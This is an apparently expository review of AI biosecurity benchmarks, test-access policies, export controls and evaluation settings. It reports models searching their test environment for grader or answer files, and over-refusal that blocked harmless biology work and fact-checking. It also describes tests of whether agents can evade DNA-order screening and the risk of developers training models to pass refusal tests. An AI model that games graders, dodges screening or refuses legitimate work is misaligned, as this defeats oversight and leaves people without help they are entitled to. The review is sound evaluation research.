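Models score higher on the HPCT than on the VCT, even though the HPCT's topics are closer to misuse. The experts also found the HPCT easier, so its questions may be less difficult. Its lack of images probably doesn't explain the gap, because virologists did about equally badly on the VCT's text-only questions. Whatever the cause, the level of concern about a topic is a poor guide to how hard its questions are.

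The HPCT is also becoming less useful for ranking models. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the top five were within one point of each other. Beam came first on the HPCT but eighth on the MBCT.

A score near 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of almost ten points in each direction, if the questions are treated as a sample of all those the writers could have asked. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's HPCT score with a margin of only 0.2 points. It ran the model at least ten times on the same questions, which reduces the uncertainty from the model's varying answers but not the uncertainty from the small number of questions.

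Refusals also make models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions and over half of the MBCT questions. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been the easier ones, so its lead is hard to interpret.

### World-Class Biology

World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, including experimental design and inference from one species to another. Test-takers write answers in their own words, and graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid. This format prevents the shortcuts that multiple-choice questions allow, but it makes the score depend on the grader. Reflection AI had three language models vote on each answer.

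PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That was the largest improvement between the two models that SecureBio measured on any of its knowledge tests. Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, the highest of the downloadable models. The gap between closed and downloadable models is much wider on this test than on the HPCT, where GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and Beam 61%.

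WCB's 96 questions are grouped into 46 scenarios, with up to six related questions each. A model that misreads one scenario may get several questions wrong, so the test gives less information than 96 unrelated questions would.

SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the VCT and slightly higher on the HPCT, but lower on the MBCT and WCB. Whether the newer model appears to have improved therefore depends on which test an evaluator uses.

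### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, comes from the research organisation FutureHouse. Ho and Berg judged both it and WMDP largely saturated. Its questions cover everyday research skills, and AI companies usually run only some of its parts. The ProtocolQA part tests whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory protocol, and the CloningScenarios part tests whether it can follow the many steps needed to build and copy a piece of DNA.

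The best scores on both parts more than doubled in the roughly three years to May 2025. By then, the leading models had passed the expert baseline on CloningScenarios without using software tools. Nearly all of LAB-Bench's content is ordinary biology, so it was never a misuse test. It is now mainly useful for checking smaller models and for comparison with results from 2024.

### Tests of what agents can do

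SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench. In one task, an agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join. In another, it programs a robot to measure and mix liquids. The benchmark also tests whether agents can evade the screening of DNA orders.

The human baseline came from PhD biologists with at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two in programming. Every model that SecureBio tested outperformed the median expert on every task, and the best models scored perfectly on both the DNA-division and robot tasks. Those two tasks use methods with plenty of public documentation. They also involve writing Python code, where models beat the biologists most consistently. Part of the gap therefore reflects programming skill, and a biologist working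 with a good programmer would have done better than the baseline suggests.

In June 2025, SecureBio also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini the kit instructions, the positions of the reagents and live photographs of the robot. When the code produced errors, the assistant passed on the error messages and the model corrected the code. All three runs assembled the DNA, which SecureBio confirmed by sequencing. The trial was small and covered only one routine procedure, but it is direct evidence that good performance on this task can translate to real laboratory work, at least when a person is there to load the robot.

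ABC-Bench is close to saturation on the DNA-division task. Reflection AI gave 13 downloadable models ten sequences and three attempts at each. Three of the models passed every completed attempt, and Beam passed 23 out of 28. Eleven of the 13 models solved every sequence in at least one of the three attempts. This more generous measure may be closer to real use, because a person can usually try again.

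Agents can also look for shortcuts. During the DNA-division task, Beam and another model searched their working environment for files whose names suggested a grader or a list of expected answers. They found nothing useful, and two of the three models with perfect scores searched rarely or not at all. If the test had hidden its answers less carefully, such searches could have inflated scores.

A related benchmark, ABLE, has nine tasks that involve using biological AI tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3, to redesign a protein. Refusals dominate its results. On the planning task, GPT-5.5 refused to help in every run, but then often researched an alternative that met many of the marking criteria. SecureBio therefore recorded both a 100% refusal rate and a positive score on that task. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat every other model on each task it did not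 refuse.

ReproBAIT is more demanding, because an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on average, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% depending on the task. Scores can exceed 100% because a rebuilt tool can outperform the original, which should delay saturation, but the scores don't measure how long a human specialist would need to do the same work.

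OpenAI's internal EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in biology. Turner notes that it grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty. The distinction is useful because a model can be strong on established knowledge but weak on new ideas. Two experts in pandemic science who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats, even though it had one of the highest VCT scores on record.

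### SecureBio's dashboard and the Bio Capabilities Index

In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard called Trends in Biology, which shows its scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio runs every model through the same process with the same settings, so the dashboard is better for comparing models than the companies' own reports are. The dashboard covers more than a dozen measures, including the BioTIER test of refusals.

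The dashboard also combines the results into a single number, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure from the research organisation Epoch AI. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

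The slope *a* describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, it should score about 88%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the whole table of scores. This allows comparisons between two models that took different tests, if enough other models took both tests. Ellison and colleagues used a related technique, item response theory, on individual tasks instead of whole tests.

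An index of this kind is useful for following the general trend, and it handles saturation sensibly because a very easy test has little effect on the ranking of strong models. However, it assumes one underlying ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's results don't fit that assumption well, since the model gained in virology and lost ground elsewhere, and a single number would hide that difference. The separate scores are more useful to someone worried about a particular kind of misuse.

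### Choosing a test

The VCT and WCB currently leave the strongest models the most room to score higher, which makes them the most useful tests for ranking those models. Adding the MBCT shows whether a change in a model's virology score reflects a wider change in laboratory knowledge. ReproBAIT suits an evaluator who is mainly concerned about skilled users with good computing resources. WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench now suit only smaller models.

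| Test | Purpose | Format | Access | Expert baseline | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Theory close to hazardous knowledge | Four options, one right | Public | About 60% | Yes, for leading models |
| VCT and VCT-v2 | Troubleshooting in virology | Select all true statements; many images | Restricted | About 22% | No, but GPT-5.5 already beat every expert |
| HPCT | Practical work with pathogens of concern | Select all true statements; text only | Not public; licensed to developers | Median below 31% | Not yet, but downloadable models are bunched together |
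| MBCT | General laboratory methods | Select all true statements; text only | Not public; licensed to developers | Median below 33% | No |
| WCB | Rare specialist knowledge | Written answers | Not public; licensed to developers | Mean below 14% | No |
| LAB-Bench | Everyday research skills | Multiple choice | Mostly public | Leading models have passed it on cloning | Largely |
| ABC-Bench | Selected steps in handling DNA | Agent with software tools | On request | Every tested model beat the median | Nearly, on two of three tasks |
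| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding biological AI tools | Agent with software tools | SecureBio runs it in its own assessments | None; compares with the published tool | No fixed ceiling |

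## Who may see the questions, and on what terms

Anyone can download some of the tests in the table above, while others are rarely shared outside SecureBio. The owner's choice of access affects who can check a test, how soon its questions end up in training data, and how much a hostile reader could learn from it. In practice there are four levels of access: open download, access on request, tests that only the owner runs, and questions that the owner shares with nobody.

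### The four levels

Anyone can download all 3,668 WMDP questions and their answers, which Li and colleagues screened for sensitive content before release. Any student can therefore check the answer key for mistakes. But nobody can recall the copies or reliably stop a company from training on them.

The same project restricts one of its other datasets. Researchers who study unlearning need text that represents the knowledge they want a model to lose. For biology, Li and colleagues collected papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, including those behind the WMDP-Bio questions. Researchers have to request this collection, though a companion collection of general biology papers is openly available. Many of the sensitive papers are free to read, so the restriction mainly protects the experts' selection, which would save a reader the work of finding the papers most relevant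 to misuse.

SecureBio asks applicants for their name, email address and institutional affiliations on the request form. They must also list every collaborator who may have access, with their affiliations, and academics must include their principal investigator, the senior scientist who leads the research group. Applicants without an affiliation or principal investigator can enter "N/A". By submitting the form, all applicants agree not to distribute the collection beyond the listed collaborators without explicit permission. They can email SecureBio if they have heard nothing after 24 hours, and this short wait suggests that the check is fairly light. The form's opening page, which contains these terms, sets no conditions for storage, security or deletion.

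The main benefit of a form like this is a record of who has the data. If a copy appeared online, SecureBio would know whom to ask, and honest recipients have a reason to be careful. The form won't stop someone who gives a false name.

The VCT is also available on request, but to a narrower group. The Frontier Model Forum, which supported the test, says in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that the dataset is open to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. SecureBio gives its own terms in an FAQ for the scientists it recruited to write questions. The FAQ doesn't mention the VCT by name, but it describes a test of practical laboratory problems with the same minimum experience for writers. SecureBio wrote that the test would not be open access, but that it might grant conditional access depending on the request. It also committed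 to sharing the results with any organisation that has a track record of handling such datasets responsibly.

SecureBio did not say what counts as a track record or describe a way to appeal. It also planned to keep the questions away from AI developers. It asked the writers not to use language models when drafting, since a question typed into a chatbot could end up in training data. SecureBio has since relaxed its position on developers, and in its review of 2025 it reported that it had licensed evaluations to several leading AI companies.

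SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, has similar terms. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) invite requests to use the test for legitimate model evaluation, and offer their data on reasonable request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. BioTIER doesn't need an answer key, because it records only whether a model helps or refuses. Marshall and colleagues warn that developers could train with the benchmark in mind. A model that had learned to refuse these prompts would look safe on the test but might still answer the same requests if they were worded differently.

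Owners can also delay a release. The research company Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats with support from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum works with. When the Forum announced the work, the dataset still had to go through an information hazard review.

At the third level, the owner runs the test and gives out only the results. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 this way between 2 and 9 April 2026. Its public report describes each test and gives scores and refusal rates, but does not include the questions. Readers therefore have to trust SecureBio's marking instead of the developer's. A test can be available at more than one level, since SecureBio licenses some tests to companies and also runs them itself. It has promised to say in future reports which tests it holds privately, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

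Finally, the owner shares some questions with nobody. SecureBio holds some back to detect leaks, so they don't need to be more dangerous than the rest. The 122 WMDP-Bio questions that Li and colleagues withheld as too sensitive could also help to detect contamination. Zephyr-7B did about equally well on the public and private questions, so if a newer model did much better on the public ones, that would suggest contamination.

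### How SecureBio protects its tests

In 2026 SecureBio published its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, which adds several rules of its own to a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Most of the added rules on test questions keep scores trustworthy, and some also limit the spread of hazardous knowledge.

SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on holdout sets with their scores on the questions it shares. Suppose a model gets 70% on 200 shared questions and 50% on 50 holdout questions. If both sets are random samples of similar questions, the standard error of the difference is

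√(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.078

This gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of ten easily could be. Small holdout sets can therefore reveal serious contamination but may miss a mild case. The holdout questions might also just be harder, which SecureBio could check by testing other models. If all the models score 20 points lower on the holdout questions, those questions are probably harder, but if only one does, it was probably trained on the shared set.

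SecureBio also adds markers called canary strings to its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked to the public. If a string appears on a website, someone has copied the file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string or rewrites them.

Companies may not train on any part of SecureBio's tests. Doing so would inflate the score and could teach the model some of the sensitive material. A contract can't prevent this by itself, so SecureBio also withholds the answers and other scoring information for the private tests it runs for developers, which makes the questions much less useful for training. A VCT question with seven statements, for example, has 128 possible selections, and a company without the key isn't told which is correct. A company could still cheat by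 paying its own virologists to work out the answers, but that would add to the expense. SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a company breaks its contract, but it does not explain how.

Companies receive only overall summary statistics, so they can't identify particular tasks and optimise for them. One question on the original VCT is worth about 0.3 percentage points, which is as large as the margin of error SecureBio reported for GPT-5.5's score. A developer who changed a model's answer to one question would therefore have trouble seeing the effect in the total, but could easily see it if given a mark for every question.

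However, withholding the answers and individual marks makes errors harder to find. SecureBio has seen models consistently disagree with the experts' answer key on a few VCT questions. A developer with good biologists might be able to show that the key was wrong, but not if it sees only an overall score. SecureBio promises to publish corrections when it finds errors in its own reports.

SecureBio can also change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. For example, it could turn away a developer who wanted detailed results to make a model better at hazardous work. But declining may leave a model with no independent assessment, possibly one from a developer that deserves more scrutiny than most. SecureBio has published no detailed criteria for these decisions and has not committed to announcing them.

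The rules also don't mention developers' records of the questions. A closed model usually runs on computers that its developer controls, so the questions pass through those computers during a test. Holdout questions would too if SecureBio used them on a closed model. Unless the contract limits what the developer may record, the developer could learn a question the first time SecureBio used it.

### US export controls

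The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, control the export of goods, software and "technology", meaning information for developing, producing or using a product. One of the ten categories listed in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* includes microorganisms and toxins. According to Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the controls apply to technology that is "required" for work with a listed item. A question about a standard laboratory method is therefore less likely to be controlled than one about producing a particular listed pathogen.

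Publishing unclassified information generally takes it outside these regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the public must be able to get the information and pass it on without restriction. *Publicly Available*, a guidance page from the US national laboratory SLAC, gives posting on a public website as an example. WMDP's questions appear to qualify, so a researcher could normally send them to a colleague abroad without an export licence. Li and colleagues had lawyers check these regulations, and the separate ones for military items, before the release.

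Keeping information private can bring it under export regulations. These regulations exempt technology that results from fundamental research, provided the researchers intend to publish it. Under BIS's rule *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the regulations apply to results within their scope once someone decides to restrict them. The VCT could therefore face legal limits that don't apply to WMDP. There is little point in controlling exports of a test that anyone can download, though it seems backwards to put more limits on the one that is harder for a hostile government to obtain.

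Even if the export regulations apply to a dataset, whether sharing it requires a licence depends on what the information is, where it is going and who will receive it. SecureBio left the most hazardous virology out of the VCT, which makes it less likely that the questions contain controlled technology. It says it makes every effort to follow export law, with advice from lawyers. But its published rules don't give an export classification for any of its tests, so people who receive a test need to ask for its classification.

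Sharing information inside the United States can also count as an export. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the country. The rules don't apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. If a professor in Boston shows controlled technical data to a student on a visa, the law treats this as an export to the student's country.

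Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most university research does not involve deemed exports. A restricted test is less typical, because the fundamental research exemption covers a project's results but not controlled technology provided to researchers for the work. A paper reporting VCT scores would normally be a result, while the VCT questions are an input.

### Sharing methods across borders

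Evaluators from different countries also need to compare methods, and NTI and Concordia AI convene a working group for this purpose. Under its August 2026 terms, members may present or discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and must keep their analysis high-level, with no operational detail. The terms prohibit sharing exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, unpublished technical material and biological protocols. They also prohibit sharing troubleshooting guidance, which is the subject of the VCT.

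Participation is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership list. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. NTI says the rule doesn't permit anyone to disclose restricted information, even with names removed. The group's written work is also checked against these rules before it circulates.

These limits make it easier for evaluators from China and the United States to meet, because public information raises fewer problems with export law and company secrets. They also restrict what the group can find out. If two institutes report different scores for the same model, members can compare the published settings, but they can't compare the private questions to see whether one set was harder. The group may instead outline a study for each organisation to carry out separately.

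The ban on exact prompts has no stated exception for published ones, so it might prevent a member from quoting a WMDP question that anyone can download. NTI hasn't published a penalty for breaking the rules.

### A worked case: a university tests an open model

Suppose a professor at a US university and two doctoral students want to test a downloadable model on WMDP-Bio and the VCT. One of the students is in the country on a visa, and the group may later add a collaborator in Brazil.

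Researchers can download the model and WMDP-Bio and start immediately. They don't need to request the restricted collection of papers, which is for unlearning. They have to apply to SecureBio for the VCT, and their application will be stronger if they explain the project, list everyone who will see the questions and describe how they have handled sensitive data before.

| | WMDP-Bio questions | WMDP-Bio paper collection | VCT |
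|---|---|---|---|
| How to get it | Download | SecureBio's request form | Apply to SecureBio |
| Storage | No special protection needed | No conditions on the form's opening page | No public rules for recipients |
| Sharing | Open, subject to the dataset's licence | Listed collaborators only, unless SecureBio agrees | Depends on the terms of access |
| Publishing | Scores, and questions if the licence allows | Findings, but not the collection | Overall scores; ask before quoting questions |

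SecureBio has no public storage rules for people who receive the VCT, so the group should ask for written terms on who may open the files, whether backups are allowed and when to delete everything. Until then, it would be sensible to keep the questions on an encrypted drive that only the three of them can use. The model's saved output needs the same protection, because it may repeat the questions.

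Running the model on the university's own computers keeps the questions away from outside companies. If the group rents access to the model instead, the hosting company receives every question. If students paste a question into a commercial chatbot for help marking an answer, the chatbot's provider receives that question too. SecureBio's public rules don't cover either case for academic users, so the group should get permission before doing either.

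The professor should ask SecureBio about the VCT's export status and check with the university's export control office before the student on a visa opens the test. They may well say that no licence is needed. Adding the collaborator in Brazil raises the same question, and requires SecureBio's agreement if the terms of access name the people who may use the data. Neither issue is likely to arise with WMDP-Bio.

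The group can publish its WMDP-Bio score and enough detail for others to repeat the test. Even if the licence allows it to reprint the questions, posting hundreds of them would create more copies for models to train on. For the VCT, publishing only an overall score is safest. SecureBio's rule about summary statistics concerns what it gives to companies, so it may not apply to what academics publish. For example, it is unclear whether they could report separate scores for questions with and without images, as SecureBio does.

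The professor should also read any clause that lets SecureBio review the paper. BIS accepts some reviews, such as a sponsor's check for its own proprietary information, without treating the research as restricted. The reviews it lists for universities do not include a private test owner's check for hazardous content. If SecureBio could forbid publication, the group might lose the fundamental research exemption for some of its results, at least until the restriction ended. This would matter only if the results contained technology that the regulations cover. A table of scores probably wouldn't, but an appendix explaining why the model got particular questions wrong might.

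### Who gets left out

Requiring a record of handling sensitive data responsibly makes access hard for newcomers, who have few chances to build one until someone gives them access. Independent researchers and small universities may also lack the contacts at SecureBio that a well-known laboratory might have. The published terms include no figures on how many requests SecureBio accepts or declines, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

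Excluding these people also makes the tests less reliable, because outsiders find problems that insiders leave alone. Ho and Berg spotted the unexplained 125% threshold in Anthropic's account just by reading it closely, but outsiders can't check the questions that way without access to them. Li and colleagues also argued that private benchmarks hold back research on reducing misuse.

The usual reply is that access can be controlled without excluding researchers. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive biological data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced. Pannu was talking about data for training biological AI models, and the argument applies only partly to tests. A few hundred questions teach a model much less than a large dataset does, so releasing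 them is probably less dangerous. But a leak can also ruin a test as a measurement, which is another reason to keep it secret. That reason becomes weaker once the test is saturated, though any hazard in the content remains. Test owners should therefore review their restrictions from time to time, as the report that Axios covers recommends for governments' restrictions on data.

Vetting has weaknesses, which Marshall and colleagues discuss in connection with letting verified scientists use less restricted models. Most of them also apply to datasets. People can share login details or fake credentials, and institutions differ in how well they supervise staff. Checking identity is also much easier than checking intent. A university email address is some evidence of where a person works but little evidence of what they plan to do. A strict credential requirement could therefore exclude honest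 independent researchers while still admitting a professor who is dishonest about their plans.

The form for requesting the WMDP-Bio papers handles access fairly well. It lets people without an institution apply, requires applicants to name everyone who will have access, and promises a quick response. SecureBio has reason to check applicants for the VCT more closely, because a leak would do more damage to that test. But it could publish its criteria, give reasons when it declines a request, and accept a reference from an experienced researcher in place of a track record.

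SecureBio could also test open models for people it doesn't want to give the questions to. They would name a model, and SecureBio would download it, run the VCT and send back the score. This would take SecureBio staff time and computing, and the outsiders still couldn't examine the questions or challenge the answer key.

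## Testing a model: access, settings and scoring

An evaluator needs a model that will answer the benchmark's questions. Many biosecurity questions resemble requests that AI companies try to block, so a model capable of answering them can score low when tested through an ordinary account. The evaluator also has to choose settings, such as how long the model may reason, and decide how to score refusals.

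### What an ordinary account lets through

Developers of closed models usually train the model to decline some requests and also add classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. In its GPT-5.5 results, SecureBio counts model refusals and content-filter refusals separately. The distinction matters because a developer can switch off a classifier for a test without changing the model.

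Both kinds of protection can block harmless work. When Turner (2026) used AI agents to fact-check his review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, he got so many refusals that he checked it by hand instead.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse questions like those in the VCT, which might trigger refusals because they are closer to practical laboratory work than a review article is. With its external filters off, GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on the VCT's sister test, the HPCT.

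Some systems pass a blocked question to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5 answers in place of the more capable Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then cut these fallbacks by about 85% in August 2026. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anyone who ran the VCT on Fable 5 through a normal account could therefore have mostly measured Opus 5. Users can see when a fallback happens, but a testing script that saves only the answers might not record it.

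### Programmes for vetted biologists

AI companies now give some biologists fuller access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets terms for organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about their misconduct policies, their controls against insider threats, and the named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its discretion without a refund.

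OpenAI restricts its specialist life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, more tightly. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the company first offered it only to selected enterprise customers with strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a service for selected institutions that allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks material associated with weapons. OpenAI continues to monitor the service for abuse.

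Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In late August 2026, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on a programme for its more capable Mythos class. Vetted researchers can now apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of agentic scientific research and Fable scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The gap might be much larger on a virology test, where the safeguards would activate more often.

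These programmes are for people who do biology, and they suit evaluators less well. OpenAI's list of approved uses includes biosecurity activities, which could cover running a benchmark, though the terms don't mention it. Any remaining blocks could lower the score. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default to monitor safety. If an academic group ran a restricted test this way, the company would keep copies of the questions for that long, and the test's owner would have to agree.

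Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic suspended access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, then restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. An evaluator halfway through a series of runs would have had to stop.

### Four forms of access for evaluators

Evaluators who work directly with a developer can ask for model versions that are not available to the public. SecureBio calls a version with no external filters and no trained refusal behavior "railfree", while other evaluators call it "helpful-only".

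| Access | What the evaluator tests | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | The released model with all its safeguards | Help that an ordinary user can get |
| Filters off | The model without external classifiers, still trained to refuse | Help available if the classifiers fail or the developer disables them |
| Safety training removed | A version with no classifiers and no learned refusals | Something close to the model's full knowledge |
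| Open weights | The model's own files, on the evaluator's computers | Help that anyone who downloads the model can get, now or after modifying it |

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, to test what users will be able to do with it. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, to test what users could do if the safeguards failed. SecureBio promises to disclose which versions it used for each test and to say publicly if its access was too limited. In its own trials, Anthropic also gave trusted parties a version of Claude without safeguards, to measure the most the model could do.

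Researchers also classify access by how far an evaluator can look inside a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the output. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals all of them and allows further training. An evaluator who can only query a railfree model, meaning one with its refusals removed, still has black-box access. This may be enough for a knowledge test, since removing the refusals usually matters more than seeing the internals.

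Grey-box access can make a multiple-choice test more precise if it includes log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each answer. An evaluator can then distinguish a model that gives the right option a 95% chance from one that gives it 30% and happens to choose it, without asking the question dozens of times.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box for a model significantly more capable than the last, and white-box where the decision to release depends on the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also favours matching the depth of testing to the risk, but leaves more of the judgement to developers. It stresses that full replication is expensive and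 could expose company secrets. Both concerns are real, but the Forum's members are the companies under test, so they have an interest in limiting outside access.

### Security conditions

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a railfree model to do harm, and that a leak could reveal weaknesses in a developer's classifiers. They suggest giving evaluators only the access their work requires and adopting safeguards that other industries already use, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which files.

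For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worked with 39 experts to sort the dangers of such access into seven categories. Some dangers concern the model itself, such as theft or tampering. Others are ordinary security failures, such as stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and accounts that still work after the assessment has ended. Their framework assigns each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Google funded the project, which covers only closed models.

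Security and good measurement can conflict. Hurel and colleagues recommend access that expires, while Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version of a model so that others can repeat the results. If access expires and a reader finds an error six months after an assessment, the evaluator may be unable to rerun the test. A developer could reduce this problem by storing the tested version securely and reopening access when someone raises a serious doubt.

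Evaluators avoid much of this negotiation with open-weight models. They can keep a copy, run it on a computer with no internet connection and retest the same version years later.

### How SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an outside evaluation fits into a release schedule. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions that were candidates for launch on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November.

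The work took three weeks, but SecureBio had only one week with the updated versions. Some evaluators have had even less time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days. The early findings were useful because they reached OpenAI while it could still change the model.

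The versions SecureBio tested all came from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but had different safeguards. Some had the full set planned for release, another had the external biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version had neither built-in nor external safeguards. The assessment also revealed a weakness in the built-in safeguards of one early version, and OpenAI corrected the weakness before release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

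A fully filtered model's score reveals very little about its capability. Suppose the filters block 300 of the VCT's 322 questions and the model gets 13 of the other 22 right. The filters would give it a score of 4% on the whole test, far below the virologists' average, even if it could have answered most of the blocked questions correctly. The model's knowledge still matters because, as SecureBio points out, people may find ways past the filters, and developers may turn them off for trusted customers.

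SecureBio warns that refusal-corrected scores, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the VCT, do not measure how much help users can get from the released product.

On SecureBio's chart, four pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62% on the VCT. That range is as wide as GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra, so the gain alone is weak evidence that the newer model knows more virology.

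Comparisons between models are unreliable when the models are tested with different protections. In April 2026 SecureBio ran BioTIER, its refusal test, on GPT-5.5 and found that the model refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had been tested with OpenAI's classifiers and GPT-5.5 without them, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well the released GPT-5.5 would refuse.

### Settings that move a score

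NTI (2026) treats an evaluation result as describing a specified system tested under a specified procedure. The system includes the model and its instructions, tools and safeguards, so a statement such as "GPT-5.5 scores 52% on the VCT" is incomplete without the settings.

Reasoning effort, or how much reasoning the tester allows before each answer, is one of the most important settings. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort. For its comparison of downloadable models, Reflection AI used the highest effort each model offered, with a limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. A model got no credit for a question if it reached the limit before answering. This rule is fair, but a model that reasons at great length could lose marks on questions it was about to get right.

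More reasoning also costs more. If a model writes 20,000 tokens for each question, ten runs of the original VCT produce about 64 million tokens. At Mythos 5.2's starting price of $40 per million, the output alone would cost about $2,600. A university group might lower the reasoning effort or do fewer runs to save money, either of which would make the result less informative.

Tools can also help a model. Reflection AI asked its knowledge questions in a single turn without tools, whereas the virologists who set the VCT's human baseline could use the internet. The models were therefore at a disadvantage, but they still outscored the virologists by a wide margin. Web search would make the conditions more equal, but the search terms could reveal parts of a restricted question to an outside company.

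Some models run inside a harness, which is software that lets them use tools and work through a task in steps. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the VCT without Codex, OpenAI's harness. The harness matters more in agentic tests, because a small error can ruin a long task. For example, SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then submit a Python script with the wrong indentation.

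Time limits affect agentic scores too. In Reflection AI's DNA-division task, each attempt could last up to two and a half hours or 800 messages. Two of Beam's 30 attempts ran out of time after the model repeatedly called tools incorrectly, and Reflection AI excluded both from the score. Counting them as failures would have lowered Beam's score from 82% to 77%.

A model that can't process images can attempt fewer than half of the questions in VCT-v2. For a model that can, the tester should check that the images are large enough to read when the model receives them, because a blurred photograph of cells tests the model's ability to make out the image more than its knowledge of virology.

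Small details of the prompt can also matter. In the VCT and related tests, the testing software shows models a template for the answer line, with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's output before marking. The Frontier Model Forum says outside teams who repeat a test often find that a model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. Temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, can change results as well.

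Because of that randomness, a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to two-thirds of the VCT's questions and has an even chance of being right on each of the others. Its score will typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points between single runs, by 0.9 points between averages of three runs, and by 0.5 points between averages of ten. SecureBio runs its knowledge tests at least ten times and Reflection AI three times. Limits on how many questions an ordinary account can send may make this many runs impossible.

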